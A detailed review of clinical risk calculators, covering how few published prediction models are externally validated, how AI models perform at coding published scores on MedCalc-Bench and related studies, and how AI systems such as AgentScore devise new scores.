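External validation also seems to have become more common over time. Alpers and Westphal (2026), in *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling*, counted 33 publications on clinical prediction models in 2001 and 4,354 in 2025. The share whose abstracts described an external validation rose from 3% to 14%. They used an automatic keyword search, which can undercount or overcount validations. Abstracts often omit a validation that the full paper contains. In the review of drug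 resistance, 19% of regression abstracts mentioned one, compared with 48% of the regression papers read in full. But when Alpers and Westphal read 90 papers from 2021 that seemed to include an external validation, 19% only discussed it as future work.

### Why researchers build more models than they test

Researchers can build a model with one dataset, but they need a second to validate it externally, and that one usually belongs to another institution. *Creating strong predictive models in oncology* notes that large collections of electronic health records have made it easier than ever to find associations, build a model and publish a paper.

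Other researchers often can't test these calculators either, because they don't have the formulas. Of the 381 new covid-19 models, 69% came without the underlying equation, and two-thirds of the articles in Arshi and colleagues' sample did not present the final model.

The rewards also favour new models. Arshi and colleagues suggest that funders' emphasis on novelty may discourage researchers from evaluating existing ones. A study showing that an existing calculator overestimates risk in, say, Leeds would be useful to patients there, but harder to present as a discovery than a new model.

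Journals don't require validation before publication. Among the 606 covid-19 entries, 96 had neither internal nor external validation. Reporting guidelines have not fixed this, because authors can ignore them. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* found that 53 studies met an average of 34% of the reporting requirements.

Some journals check very little about the data behind the prediction models they publish. In an extreme case, Gibson, White and colleagues found 125 peer-reviewed studies that had built models on two datasets about stroke and diabetes from Kaggle, a website where users share data (*Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance in clinical prediction model research*, 2026). Neither dataset came with any information on when, where, why or how it was collected. *'Comically bad' datasets used to train clinical models for stroke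 and diabetes* (Retraction Watch, 2026) describes thousands of duplicated patient observations and very few missing values, which is unlikely in real medical records. There was evidence that three of the models had been used in clinical practice.

### How a calculator reaches a website or a guideline

Markowetz (2024), in *All models are wrong and yours are useless*, says that most published models are never used in practice. The ones that doctors know have usually passed a further selection after publication.

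MDCalc, a website that millions of clinicians use, chooses calculators by their evidence, their usefulness at the bedside, and how many users ask for them. According to its *Where do these scores come from?*, a score generally needs a peer-reviewed publication and at least one validation study in an external group of patients. The site has just over 800 tools, or roughly one for every 300 articles that have introduced a prediction model. The ratio for risk calculators is lower because some of the tools are drug-dosing aids or diagnostic criteria.

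One external validation is more than most models have, but it could be old, come from a very different hospital, or report only the AUROC. The rule also doesn't require evidence that using the score improves care. Soleimanpour and Bann (2022), in *Clinical risk calculators informing the decision to admit*, read the original studies behind 22 MDCalc calculators that advise on hospital admission. In those studies, twelve calculators were validated prospectively on different patients, two were validated retrospectively on different patients, four were validated only on a split of the original data, and four were not validated at all. Only one of the 22 studies measured the effect of using the score. MDCalc may still have followed its rule, because later studies could have supplied the missing validation.

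In December 2025, MDCalc announced a rating for every tool, based partly on PROBAST, and expected to show the ratings in early 2026. In a later post, *Grading the Calculators*, MDCalc still said the ratings would launch "soon".

Guideline panels can set stricter tests. *Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Adults with Guillain–Barré Syndrome* covers a nerve disease that can cause paralysis. It calls a prediction model "reliable" only if its AUROC exceeds 0.8, the evidence is of at least moderate quality, and any external validations that reported calibration show no sign of miscalibration. A model can therefore meet the last condition if no validation study measured calibration, which is usually the case in fields such as liver failure.

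A calculator can also reach users without anyone selecting it. Researchers themselves put 35 of the new covid-19 models online as web calculators. The Medical Republic reported in *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets* that eleven of the models built on the Kaggle data became computer or phone tools, and that two of these, both stroke calculators, were still online in July 2026.

### Do AI-written calculators continue the problem or make it worse?

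This record supports the argument that AI-written calculators merely continue an old problem, and the argument is largely right for a formula that a chatbot fits to the user's own data. The Korean retinopathy calculator has published weights and was later tested, so it meets the standard better than most of the articles that Arshi and colleagues sampled. Its companion for macular oedema had too few cases, as did many covid-19 models.

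The argument is weaker for a score that a general model devises from memory, because most of the weak published models were at least fitted to patient data. It also fails when the doctor could use a better existing score. A doctor who asks a chatbot for a new pneumonia score could have used CURB-65, which independent researchers have tested, so the new score should be compared with CURB-65 rather than with the average published model.

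Others may conclude that AI makes the problem worse, because an ad hoc calculator comes without peer review, a paper or a named author. Of these, the lack of peer review looks the least serious. From July 2020, Wynants and colleagues added only peer-reviewed papers to their review, and the great majority of models were still at high risk of bias. Peer reviewers also approved the Kaggle studies. Reviewers may have rejected many worse models, but nobody has counted them.

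The lack of a paper matters more, because it makes a flawed calculator harder to find. Gibson and colleagues could find the Kaggle studies by searching the literature, trace the data and ask journals to act. Seven of the articles had been retracted by July 2026, according to QUT (2026), the Australian university that led the research. That search would not find a web page that a surgeon made for one clinic. But a paper can also give a bad model undeserved authority, and 86 review articles had cited the Kaggle models. A colleague can at least check the computation in an AI-written page, which is impossible for the many published models that lack an equation.

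Critics can question a named author. Retraction Watch reports that when Gibson and his colleague Adrian Barnett challenged one Kaggle paper, its corresponding author replied that 25 other articles had used the same dataset. This was a poor defence, and the journal retracted the paper because the authors couldn't establish where the data came from. A surgeon can answer for a calculator in the same way if colleagues who receive the link know who made it.

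The biggest effect of AI may be that more weak calculators reach patients. Most poor published models do no harm because no doctor uses them. No journal, calculator website or guideline panel screens an ad hoc calculator, and its maker usually wants to use it for a patient that week. Even if AI-written calculators were as good as the average published model, doctors would probably use a much larger share of them.

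## Do AI models code published scores correctly?

AI models usually code a published score correctly when they have its formula, and less reliably when they don't. In *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 write code for 55 medical calculators. When the model didn't look up the formulas, its code never crashed but gave the wrong answer for about a quarter of patients, even with correct inputs. When it looked up the formulas and tested its code on examples, about one answer in twenty was wrong.

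A copy of a published score can go wrong at four steps. The model may choose an unsuitable score, recall the wrong formula or an old version of it, or make a mistake in the computation. The inputs may also be wrong, for instance if someone treats a missing test result as normal. With an ad hoc calculator, the user normally enters the inputs and the model does the other three steps.

Most of the research has studied models that work out each patient's result afresh from the notes, so its error rates don't transfer directly to a web page calculator that a model codes once. A chatbot working afresh can get one patient right and the next one wrong. An error in code affects every patient it applies to, but a tester can find it and fix it permanently.

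### Choosing the score

In an early comparison covering 35 calculators, OpenAI's o1 chose the right calculator for 66% of 100 questions, while two human annotators averaged 79.5%. About half of the best models' mistakes came from misunderstanding the question or the case, and only 7% from not knowing the calculators. But o1 dates from 2024, so these figures are weak evidence about current models.

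Most later tests skip this step by naming the calculator. *MedCalc-Pro* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses more realistic requests, such as asking which tools would assess a patient's risks of stroke and bleeding before treatment with blood thinners. MedRaC, an existing system that looks up a formula before calculating, performed reasonably well when the request named the calculator. In the hardest group of cases, where the request gave only a clinical goal and one score depended on another, it never found a usable calculator. The models in this study were weaker than the best ones now available.

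A surgeon who asks for "the risk of a serious complication" has not said which score to use. Even naming a score may not be enough, because there is one Wells score for clots in the lung and another for clots in the leg. A calculator that correctly computes the wrong one would pass every test of its code.

### MedCalc-Bench and the mistakes in its own code

The standard test of medical calculation by AI is MedCalc-Bench, published in 2024. It gives a model a patient's notes and a question that calls for one of 55 calculators. The model has to find the right values in the notes, recall the formula and compute the result. Its answer must match the correct value exactly for a points score, or be within 5% of it for an equation.

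The benchmark's reference answers come from code for the same 55 calculators. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, compared each calculator with its published source, wrote tests for it, and fixed more than 20 errors in the code. The table shows four of them.

| Calculator | Mistake in the code | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Charlson index (other illnesses) | "liver_disease" misspelt as "liver_diease" | Nobody gets points for liver disease |
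| CKD-EPI 2021 (kidney function) | A constant for men is 0.7, not 0.9 | Men's kidney function looks too low |
| Morphine equivalents (opioid dose) | Fentanyl patch factor is 0.13, not 2.4 | The patch counts for about 18 times too little |
| SIRS (signs of severe infection) | One white blood cell criterion is missing | Some patients lose a point |

The misspelt name shows how code can fail silently. The program stored the patient's liver disease under one spelling and looked it up under another, so it added zero points and kept running. Errors in calculator software have also reached patients, as with the UK heart-risk score QRISK2 in 2016.

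Using the wrong constant in the kidney function equation also produces believable results. For a 60-year-old man with a creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL, the correct equation estimates kidney function at 58 mL/min/1.73 m². With the wrong constant, the estimate is 43, which would put him in a more severe stage of kidney disease.

One of the corrections is questionable. CURB-65 gives a point for urea above 7 mmol/litre. American laboratories report urea nitrogen in mg/dL, and the equivalent cut-off is 19.6. The benchmark used "above 19", which is correct for results in whole numbers. Krohn-Grimberghe changed it to "above 20", so a patient with a result of exactly 20 wrongly gets no point.

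Mistakes in the reference answers also make models' scores hard to interpret, because a model can lose marks for a correct answer. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) points out that developers increasingly use AI models to help build such benchmarks. Nusrat (2026) reports in *MedPhysBench* that an audit overseen by physicians flagged 27.3% of MedCalc-Bench's test answers as probably wrong. Most recent studies use a corrected edition, MedCalc-Bench Verified, but Krohn-Grimberghe found problems in it too.

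### Recalling the right version

Krohn-Grimberghe added each calculator's formula and scoring rules to the question to test how much of the difficulty came from recall. The accuracy of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range Chinese model, rose from 51.9% to 81.5% on 1,100 cases. A related model, GLM-4.7, improved from 36.0% to 85.5% on a smaller set. Adding step-by-step instructions as well made almost no difference.

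Krohn-Grimberghe attributes about 30 percentage points of the benchmark's difficulty to recalling formulas. That probably overstates how often models forget them, because many calculators exist in several legitimate versions, and a model that recalls a different version from the one in the benchmark is marked wrong. Supplying the formula also settles which version to use.

In *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models*, Ocampo Osorio, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) compared the benchmark's 55 formulas with current guidelines and medical literature. They flagged 16, including four that a guideline had replaced. They call the review preliminary, and only one person did it, but the examples show how much the right version of a formula can depend on country and purpose.

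| Purpose | Older version | Newer version | Where the newer one applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority for a liver transplant | MELD-Na | MELD 3.0 | US liver allocation since July 2023 |
| Kidney function | MDRD, which adjusts for race | CKD-EPI 2021, which does not | Recommended for US laboratories since 2021 |
| Stroke risk in atrial fibrillation | CHA₂DS₂-VASc | CHA₂DS₂-VA, with no point for being female | European guideline of 2024, but not the US guideline of 2023 |
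| Risk of heart disease | Framingham | PREVENT | US, from 2023 |

Krohn-Grimberghe counted MELD-Na among the benchmark's errors and replaced it with MELD 3.0, but MELD-Na is still used outside US liver allocation. A doctor whose hospital uses MELD-Na would consider the "corrected" calculator wrong.

A user may be able to spot some version changes from the page. For example, MELD 3.0 uses the patient's sex and albumin level, which MELD-Na does not. Other changes are not visible, such as the one between the 2009 and 2021 CKD-EPI equations, which both use age, sex and creatinine. For a 60-year-old man with the same creatinine level, the 2009 equation gives 54, or 63 if he is Black, because it includes a multiplier for race. The 2021 equation gives 58 in either case. One criterion for chronic kidney disease is a result that stays below 60, so the choice of version could decide whether a Black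 patient gets the diagnosis.

Even a single published equation can leave choices to the programmer. Cockcroft-Gault, which doctors use to adjust drug doses to kidney function, requires the patient's weight, but there is no consensus on whether to use actual, ideal or adjusted weight. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Unknown is not normal*, coded the equation from its original source and ran it on the benchmark's inputs. The result matched the benchmark's answer only 51% of the time, because the benchmark picks a type of weight according to body mass index. The two programs can disagree without either having a bug, so a request for "Cockcroft-Gault" has to specify which weight to use.

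### Computing the result

Language models produce text a piece at a time, which makes them prone to small errors in arithmetic. Working without tools, GLM-4.7 calculated 0.9938⁵³, the age term of the CKD-EPI equation for a 53-year-old, as 0.7246 instead of 0.7192. One error this small rarely matters, but several in one equation can add up to a wrong answer.

The usual remedy for arithmetic errors is to have the model write a short program and let a computer run it. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues tested this by giving small open models the correct formula and inputs, then having them either do the arithmetic themselves or write a new program for each patient. Writing programs raised the larger model's accuracy from 83.5% to 90.5%. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 72.0% to 75.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. In many of the remaining errors, the model converted units unnecessarily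 or picked the neighbouring row in a points table.

When the same models had to recall the formula and find the inputs themselves, accuracy fell to 44.7% for the larger one and 28.0% for the smaller. Running code ensures that the arithmetic is done as written, but it can't correct a formula the model recalled incorrectly.

Stronger models do much better. Anthropic's February *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 reports that the model scored 86.2% on MedCalc-Bench Verified and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 85.2%. Both models could write and run code but had to read the patient notes themselves. Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 has a healthcare section on HealthBench, a different set of medical tests.

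A perfect score may be impossible because of flaws in the benchmark. To estimate the ceiling, Krohn-Grimberghe took the 198 cases that GLM-4.6V still got wrong when given the formula and instructions, and gave them to GPT-5.2 with search and other tools. It solved 140. Of the other 58, 29 looked like mistakes by the model, 19 came from faults in the benchmark and 10 were ambiguous. Adding the 140 to the 902 that GLM-4.6V had solved gives 94.7%, and counting the faulty and ambiguous cases as correct raises this to 97.4%. The estimate assumes that GPT-5.2 would have solved everything the weaker model solved, which Krohn-Grimberghe didn't test.

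Nusrat's results from October 2026 include newer models. They concern medical physics, such as calculating how long a radiotherapy machine should run to deliver a dose, so they are only indirect evidence about risk scores. The problems supplied the patient's data but often left out the equations. Twelve models scored between 33.3% and 100%, and the best four scored at least 99.3%. Of the nine answers marked wrong for those four, only five contained a mistake by the model. The best current models can therefore recall and compute complicated medical formulas almost perfectly, at least when the problem is clearly stated.

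Weaker models sometimes repeated the same mistake. In one type of problem, Claude Sonnet 5.5 left out a correction for the patient's distance from the radiation source in 19 of 20 cases. In one published example, this omission changes the result by only 3%, so a physicist might not notice it. If a model made such a mistake when writing a calculator, it would affect every patient who needed the correction.

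A model that uses a formula correctly may still miss someone else's mistake in it. Claude Opus 5.5 included the distance correction in all 20 of its own calculations, but when Nusrat showed it 20 final results that a colleague had calculated without the correction, it accepted six.

### Writing the code once and testing it

Researchers have tried for several years to have tools do the calculation instead of the language model. AgentMD (2024) automated the collection of medical calculators that a model could use as tools. RiskAgent (2025) has a model choose among tools that people have already checked. With GPT-4o, a model of that period, RiskAgent scored 67.7% on the original MedCalc-Bench.

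A library of checked tools is accurate but covers only the calculators that someone has added. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues used a library with hand-written code for 22 of the 55 calculators. Given correct inputs, it answered every question about those 22 correctly and none about the other 33. They recommend using a verified library where one exists, letting the model write a program where there isn't one, and declining to answer when neither is trustworthy.

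Zhong and colleagues went further and had a model write the library itself. This is close to what happens when a clinician asks for an ad hoc calculator, but with two extra safeguards, a search for the formula and a test of the code:

1. The system searches medical websites such as MDCalc for the calculator and records its inputs, formula, conditions and output.
2. GPT-5.5 turns this specification into a program.
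3. The system runs the program on eight past patients with known answers. If any result is wrong, the model sees the correct answer and revises the code, for up to four rounds.
4. The system stores the finished program and uses it for all later patients. A smaller model reads the notes and supplies the inputs.

They then tested the stored programs on 1,100 new patients. The table separates mistakes in the code from mistakes in reading the notes.

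| Model that wrote the code | Looked up and tested | Crashes | Accuracy with correct inputs | Accuracy from patient notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | No | 0 | 74.5% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | Yes | 21 | 84.5% | 76.2% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Yes | 4 | 89.0% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | 0 | 94.9% | 86.7% |

The first row resembles what a clinician gets by asking a chatbot for a calculator and using the result. Some of the wrong answers in that row probably used a legitimate version or output format that differed from the benchmark's, so the share that would mislead a doctor may be smaller than a quarter. For the same reason, some of the improvement to 94.9% may come from the model learning the benchmark's conventions from the eight examples. Zhong and colleagues didn't separately measure the effects of looking up the formula and testing the code. They also tested only 55 well-known calculators,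 and a model is likely to have learned less about an obscure score.

Testing on eight patients missed some bugs. One program, which converts doses between steroids, checked whether the drug's name contained "cortisone" before checking for "hydrocortisone". Because "hydrocortisone" contains "cortisone", the program treated it as cortisone, a weaker drug. For a patient taking 163 mg of hydrocortisone, it gave an equivalent dexamethasone dose of 4.89 mg, when the usual conversion gives 6.11 mg.

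Bugs like this go unnoticed because they affect only some patients. If a rule applies to one patient in twenty, there is a 66% chance (0.95⁸) that it applies to none of eight randomly chosen patients. Tests chosen to cover each rule and cut-off would be much more likely to find the mistake.

### Missing and misread inputs

A correct formula still gives a wrong answer if the inputs are wrong. In one of Krohn-Grimberghe's cases, a man had a creatinine of 1.0 mg/dL at an outpatient visit and 2.0 when he came to the emergency department six days later. GLM-4.7 used the earlier value, which raised the Cockcroft-Gault estimate of his kidney function from 30 to 61 mL/min. A doctor relying on the higher figure could give him too much of a drug that the kidneys clear.

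If a patient's notes don't mention coughing up blood, the patient may not have done so, or nobody may have asked. MedCalc-Bench treats anything the notes leave out as absent or normal, so a model can score well by making the same assumption, which would be dangerous in practice.

Vera Zúñiga, an emergency physician, measured the effect of this assumption on six calculators: HEART for chest pain, CURB-65 for pneumonia, qSOFA for sepsis, PERC and Wells for clots in the lung, and Cockcroft-Gault. The study used 1,200 invented patients, 200 for each calculator. Each input had a 30% chance of being left out of the notes, and in half the cases the patient's risk category could not be determined from the notes. A simulated clinician could answer questions about the missing facts.

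The main method in the study calculates score bounds, the lowest and highest scores the patient could have given what is missing. For a points score:

lowest score = k + l₁ + l₂ + …

highest score = k + u₁ + u₂ + …

Here k is the number of points from the documented facts, and l and u are the fewest and most points that each missing input could add. If every possible score falls in the same risk category, the program gives that category. Otherwise it asks only about missing facts that could change the category, and recalculates after each answer.

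The HEART score assigns 0 to 2 points each for the patient's history, heart tracing (ECG), age, risk factors and troponin, a blood marker of heart damage. A total of 0–3 is low risk, 4–6 is moderate and 7 or more is high. A 58-year-old with a slightly suspicious history, a normal ECG and high blood pressure as the only risk factor gets one point for age and one for blood pressure. Without a troponin result, the patient's total could be 2, 3 or 4.

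A program that treats missing results as normal would give this patient 2 points and report low risk. If the troponin later came back at more than three times the normal limit, the score would be 4 and the risk moderate, so the program would have under-triaged the patient. A program using the bounds method would prompt for the troponin result before reporting a risk level.

| Points without troponin | Possible scores | Possible categories | Ask for troponin? |
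|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0–2 or 1–3 | Low | No |
| 2 or 3 | 2–4 or 3–5 | Low or moderate | Yes |
| 4 | 4–6 | Moderate | No |
| 5 or 6 | 5–7 or 6–8 | Moderate or high | Yes |
| 7 or 8 | 7–9 or 8–10 | High | No |

A "no" means only that the result can't change the HEART category. A doctor may well need the troponin level for other reasons.

The method can also reduce the number of questions when several facts are missing. Suppose a patient has one known point and neither an ECG nor a troponin result. The score could be from 1 to 5, so both results are relevant. If the clinician reports a normal ECG, the range narrows to 1–3. The patient is then low risk on this score whatever the troponin level, so the program doesn't ask for it.

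Vera Zúñiga compared the bounds method with three alternatives. One asks about every missing input, and another treats missing inputs as normal. In the bounds method and these two, Claude Haiku 4.5 read the notes and ordinary code calculated the score. In the third alternative, Claude Opus 5.5 did the whole job as an agent, deciding what to ask and when to answer. The study tested each method with a clinician who answered nearly every question correctly and with one who sometimes didn't know the answer or got it wrong.

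| | Ask about everything | Score bounds | AI agent | Treat missing as normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct category, reliable clinician | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.6% | 91.2% |
| Questions per patient | 1.78 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.21 |
| Under-triage, reliable clinician | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 8.5% |
| Correct category, unreliable clinician | 87.0% | 87.0% | 83.5% | 88.0% |
| Under-triage, unreliable clinician | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 8.4% |

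Treating missing facts as normal put about one patient in twelve into too low a category. With an unreliable clinician, this method still had the highest accuracy of the four, because it uses few questions and so rarely fails to reach an answer, and the study counts a refusal to answer as a mistake. Choosing by accuracy alone would therefore favor the method that under-triages the most patients.

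The 8.5% depends on how much information is missing. A separate run did not fix the share of undecided cases at half and assumed that the program read the notes perfectly. In that run, treating missing inputs as normal gave the correct category for 96.4% of patients when 10% of inputs were missing, and for 82.4% when half were missing. The invented notes were also tidier than real ones, and probably easier for a Claude model to read because another Claude model wrote them.

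Vera Zúñiga also examined 584 published case reports from MedCalc-Bench. Only 52% contained enough information to determine the risk category, ranging from 90% for PERC to 13% for HEART. Doctors write case reports for other readers rather than to fill in a score, so the figure for hospital records could be different. The result still suggests that a model asked to calculate a score from notes should often ask for missing information.

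An ad hoc web page can make the same assumption without any AI reading the notes. An unticked box for "confusion" could mean that the patient is alert or that nobody has checked. Blank number boxes are just as risky. Common ways of reading one in JavaScript, the language web pages run, give either zero or a special "not a number" value. Neither is greater than 7, so a CURB-65 page would award no point for urea and show no warning unless its code checks for blanks. Leaving the urea box empty for the 72-year-old with pneumonia, whose urea was 8.1 mmol/litre, would lower her score from 3 to 2 and move her from the high-risk band to the intermediate one.

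### What correct code leaves unproven

All these tests concern verification. MedCalc-Bench marks an answer as correct if it agrees with the benchmark's calculator, whether or not that calculator predicts anything useful. The larger model in the study by Ocampo Osorio and colleagues got 90% of answers right when it wrote programs for the four calculators that guidelines have replaced.

The formula for corrected calcium shows that accurate code can even leave a doctor worse informed. Much of the calcium in blood is attached to the protein albumin, so a patient with low albumin can have a low total calcium without a real shortage. Doctors often adjust for this:

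corrected calcium = measured calcium + 0.8 × (4.0 − albumin)

A patient with a calcium of 8.0 mg/dL and an albumin of 2.5 g/dL has a corrected calcium of 9.2 mg/dL, which turns a low result into a normal one. The correction formula is short, so a model would have little trouble coding it.

Ocampo Osorio and colleagues cite a study by Desgagnés and others that checked the formula in 22,658 patients in Alberta. These patients also had a direct measurement of ionised calcium, the active form that the correction is meant to reflect. The corrected value gave the same classification (low, normal or high) as the direct measurement in 63.0% of patients, compared with 74.5% for the uncorrected value. The correction was least reliable in patients with very low albumin, the group it was designed for.

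## How good are new scores that an AI model devises?

An AI model can devise a useful new score if patient data are used to select among its ideas. In one comparison, checklists made this way ranked hospital patients by risk about as well as logistic regression, while an AI model working without the data checks did much worse. A score that ranks patients well can still give the wrong risk percentages, and the risks that AI models state directly can be wrong by a factor of ten.

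### Scores written from memory

Suppose a surgeon asks an AI model for a complication risk without naming a published score or supplying data. The model might offer 2 points for age over 75, 2 for frailty, 1 for diabetes and 1 for low albumin, and label a total of 4 or more "high risk (15%)". Every item is sensible, but the surgeon can't tell where the points, the age cutoff and the 15% came from.

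The weights and baseline risk in an ordinary calculator come from data on patients with known outcomes (*Progression to the mean*, 2026). To make a points score, researchers usually simplify the weights into whole numbers, and *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (2026) notes that even this step loses some accuracy. An AI model writing a score from memory has no patient data to work from. It may combine results from studies in its training data, or just produce numbers that resemble those in other scores.

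Even perfect recall of the studies wouldn't give the right weights, because predictors overlap. The table shows an invented group of 1,000 patients.

| Patients | Number | Complications | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 or under, not frail | 600 | 30 | 5% |
| Over 75, not frail | 200 | 10 | 5% |
| 75 or under, frail | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| Over 75, frail | 150 | 30 | 20% |

In this example, age makes no difference among equally frail patients. But most frail patients are old, so a study of age alone would find that being over 75 doubles the odds of a complication. A study of frailty alone would find that it multiplies the odds by 4.75. A model that reproduced both results correctly and combined them would give a frail patient over 75 a risk of 33%, when the true figure is 20%. Fitting both predictors together on the same patients removes the double counting. Published studies often adjust for overlap,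 but each adjusts for a different set of variables, so their results still can't be combined directly.

Cut-points are also hard to take from the literature. Many familiar thresholds mark where a test result becomes abnormal or where doctors start a treatment, but the risk of a particular complication may start to rise at a different value, or rise gradually with no step.

The baseline risk is probably the hardest part to recall, because it depends on the hospital and on what counts as a complication. Suppose a patient's risk factors triple the odds of a complication. If 2% of patients without those factors have one, this patient's risk is about 6%, but if 10% do, it is 25%. A model with a search tool could look up the complication rate in a national registry, which would be better than guessing, but that rate would still depend on the registry's patients and its definition of a complication.

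A language model can estimate from memory whether each factor raises or lowers the risk. *What Language Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes a method that uses these estimates as a starting point for a statistical model. The method tests the language model with several wordings for each factor and averages the results to set the starting value of that factor's weight. If the results differ between wordings, it treats the weight as more uncertain.

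The exact weights in a risk score may hardly matter. The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1979 that adding up predictors with equal weights often works about as well as a fitted formula, and CURB-65 gives every item one point. If so, an AI model only has to pick good items and cut-points.

### AgentScore

Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents*, tested a system that comes close to this idea. AgentScore produces a checklist of up to six yes-or-no rules, each worth one point. The main experiments used GPT-5, a model from August 2025, in the following steps:

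1. GPT-5 receives a description of the task, a list of variables and some summary statistics, but no individual patient's records. It proposes one to three rules at a time, such as "urea nitrogen of 30 or more", for up to 100 rounds.
2. Ordinary code applies each rule to patients with known outcomes. It rejects a rule whose AUROC on its own is below 0.60, and usually one that picks out almost the same patients as a rule it has already kept.
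3. The language model reviews each surviving rule and rejects any that make no clinical sense. It can't add or change rules at this step.
4. The model picks up to six rules for the checklist. The code measures how well they work together, and the model revises its choice over several rounds.
5. The code sets the number of points that counts as high risk.

The researchers estimate that a full run costs about $1.12 in model fees, so the main expense is the patient data. They used two databases of US hospital records to set eight prediction tasks. Two tasks were to predict death in hospital, four a long stay, and the other two acute kidney injury and the need for drugs to raise blood pressure. For each task, they used cross-validation with five groups of patients.

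| Method | Mean AUROC over eight tasks |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.73 |
| Logistic regression | 0.72 |
| AgentScore | 0.71 |
| AgentScore without the rounds of revision | 0.69 |
| Unconstrained language model alone | 0.59 |
| AgentScore's rules, chosen by a simple "greedy" method | 0.53 |

The average of 0.71 supports Dawes, because six rules worth one point each did almost as well as logistic regression, which can give every variable its own weight. Results varied widely, from 0.59 for predicting a long stay in patients with lung cancer to 0.81 for predicting death in patients with atrial fibrillation.

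For the 0.59 result, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues replaced the loop of proposing and testing rules with a single unconstrained language model, which had no data checks and no feedback on how its rules performed. They don't publish the prompt or specify how much information about the patients the model received. This comes closest to testing a score written from memory, but it covers only one system on eight hospital tasks. A chatbot might do better on a heavily studied outcome and worse on an obscure operation, and newer models may also do better.

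Items that each predict the outcome can still make a bad score when they are chosen one by one. Greedy selection, which normally means adding whichever rule looks best at each step, produced checklists that averaged 0.53 across eight tasks, barely better than chance, even though all the rules had passed the data checks. In three tasks the result was exactly 0.50 with no variation, which is the value the researchers assign when a method fails to produce a usable score. The other five tasks averaged only 0.55.

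Cut-points derived from data can also look odd to a doctor. One AgentScore checklist, for death in hospital with heart failure, gives a point for a creatinine between 1.5 and 5.0. If a patient's kidneys get worse and the creatinine rises from 4.9 to 5.5, the patient loses a point. The rule may reflect a real pattern in the records, perhaps because of how doctors treat the worst cases. It passed the language model's check for clinical sense.

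If a result is missing and AgentScore can't estimate it reliably, the rule that depends on it counts as not met. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues call this conservative, but it risks under-triage, just as treating missing results as normal does.

### External tests, calibration and the time horizon

Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues then tested AgentScore on patients from elsewhere. To predict deaths in intensive care, they built a checklist with data from one hospital and applied it at another. Its AUROC was 0.74, higher than those of SOFA and SAPS-I, two established scores for how ill a patient is. But Optimal Checklists, an existing method that doesn't use a language model, reached 0.76 on the same test.

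The other test concerned cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease that damages the lungs. The researchers used the records of 11,741 UK patients to build a checklist for predicting death, then tested it on 7,582 Canadian patients. Its AUROC was only 0.60, but that was higher than the AUROC of either a simple lung-function cut-off or guideline criteria for considering a lung transplant. The AUROC tends to favour scores with several levels, which puts a single cut-off at a disadvantage.

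The calibration section in the paper's appendix doesn't compare predicted risks with observed ones, only whether patients with more points had the outcome more often. They did, apart from a reversal at the bottom of the pneumonia score, where only 13 patients had no points. To calculate the AUROC, the researchers turned points into a "probability" by dividing the number of rules met by the number of rules on the checklist. This doesn't change how patients are ranked. But if a web page showed that number as a patient's risk, a heart failure patient who met three of six rules would see a 50% risk of dying in hospital, when about 5% of the heart failure patients in the data died.

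The cystic fibrosis data show why a ranking can't simply be converted into percentages. The outcome rate was 4.9% in the UK data and 32.0% in the Canadian data. A calculator whose risks were right on average for the UK patients would have predicted less than a sixth of the Canadian deaths. A gap this large probably reflects different follow-up periods or ways of counting deaths, as well as any difference in the patients. The appendix gives a three-year time horizon for the UK and no fixed number of years for Canada.

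Even the UK time horizon is inconsistent in the paper. It presents the UK checklist as an example of AgentScore's output, and the text calls it a one-year score while the table's caption gives three years. A patient gets a point for each of the following:

- lung function at 50% or less of the predicted value
- lung function at 30% or less of the predicted value
- a fall in lung function of at least 15% from the best value in five years
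- long courses of intravenous antibiotics.

A score of two points counts as high risk. The items and points are the same whether the score predicts death within one year or within three, but the risk they represent differs. If 4.9% of patients die within three years at a steady rate, about 1.7% die within one. A doctor who took 4.9% as the one-year figure would expect about 14% to die within three years, nearly three times the actual share. This mistake could affect when the doctor refers someone for a transplant, and no test of the code would catch it. The researchers describe the checklists as research products that are not for clinical use.

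### Scores fitted to a user's own spreadsheet

An agentic coding tool can take a surgeon's spreadsheet, clean it, fit a formula, test it and build the web page. The weights then come from real patients rather than from memory, which is a clear improvement. The tool can still make any mistake a human analyst can, and the user may see only the finished page.

The most common problem is likely to be too few patients. After two years, the surgeon who does 200 operations a year will have 400 records but only about 20 complications. Even a model trained on more patients can perform much worse at another hospital. *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (Bateni and Abdolali, 2026) describes a system for diagnosing appendicitis in which a language model extracts facts from notes and a conventional machine learning model, trained on 580 children at a hospital in Regensburg, Germany, calculates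 the risk. On 202 other children from that hospital, the system's AUROC was 0.982. On 301 children in Düsseldorf it was 0.804, and the calibration slope was 0.51, so the predictions were far too extreme. The system correctly cleared 76% of the children without appendicitis in Regensburg, but only 39% in Düsseldorf.

Some of the first result may come from leakage, the use of inputs that aren't available at the time of prediction and can reveal the answer. The appendicitis system's inputs include length of hospital stay, which could reveal who had appendicitis because children who have an operation probably stay longer. Bateni and Abdolali didn't test how much this input contributed.

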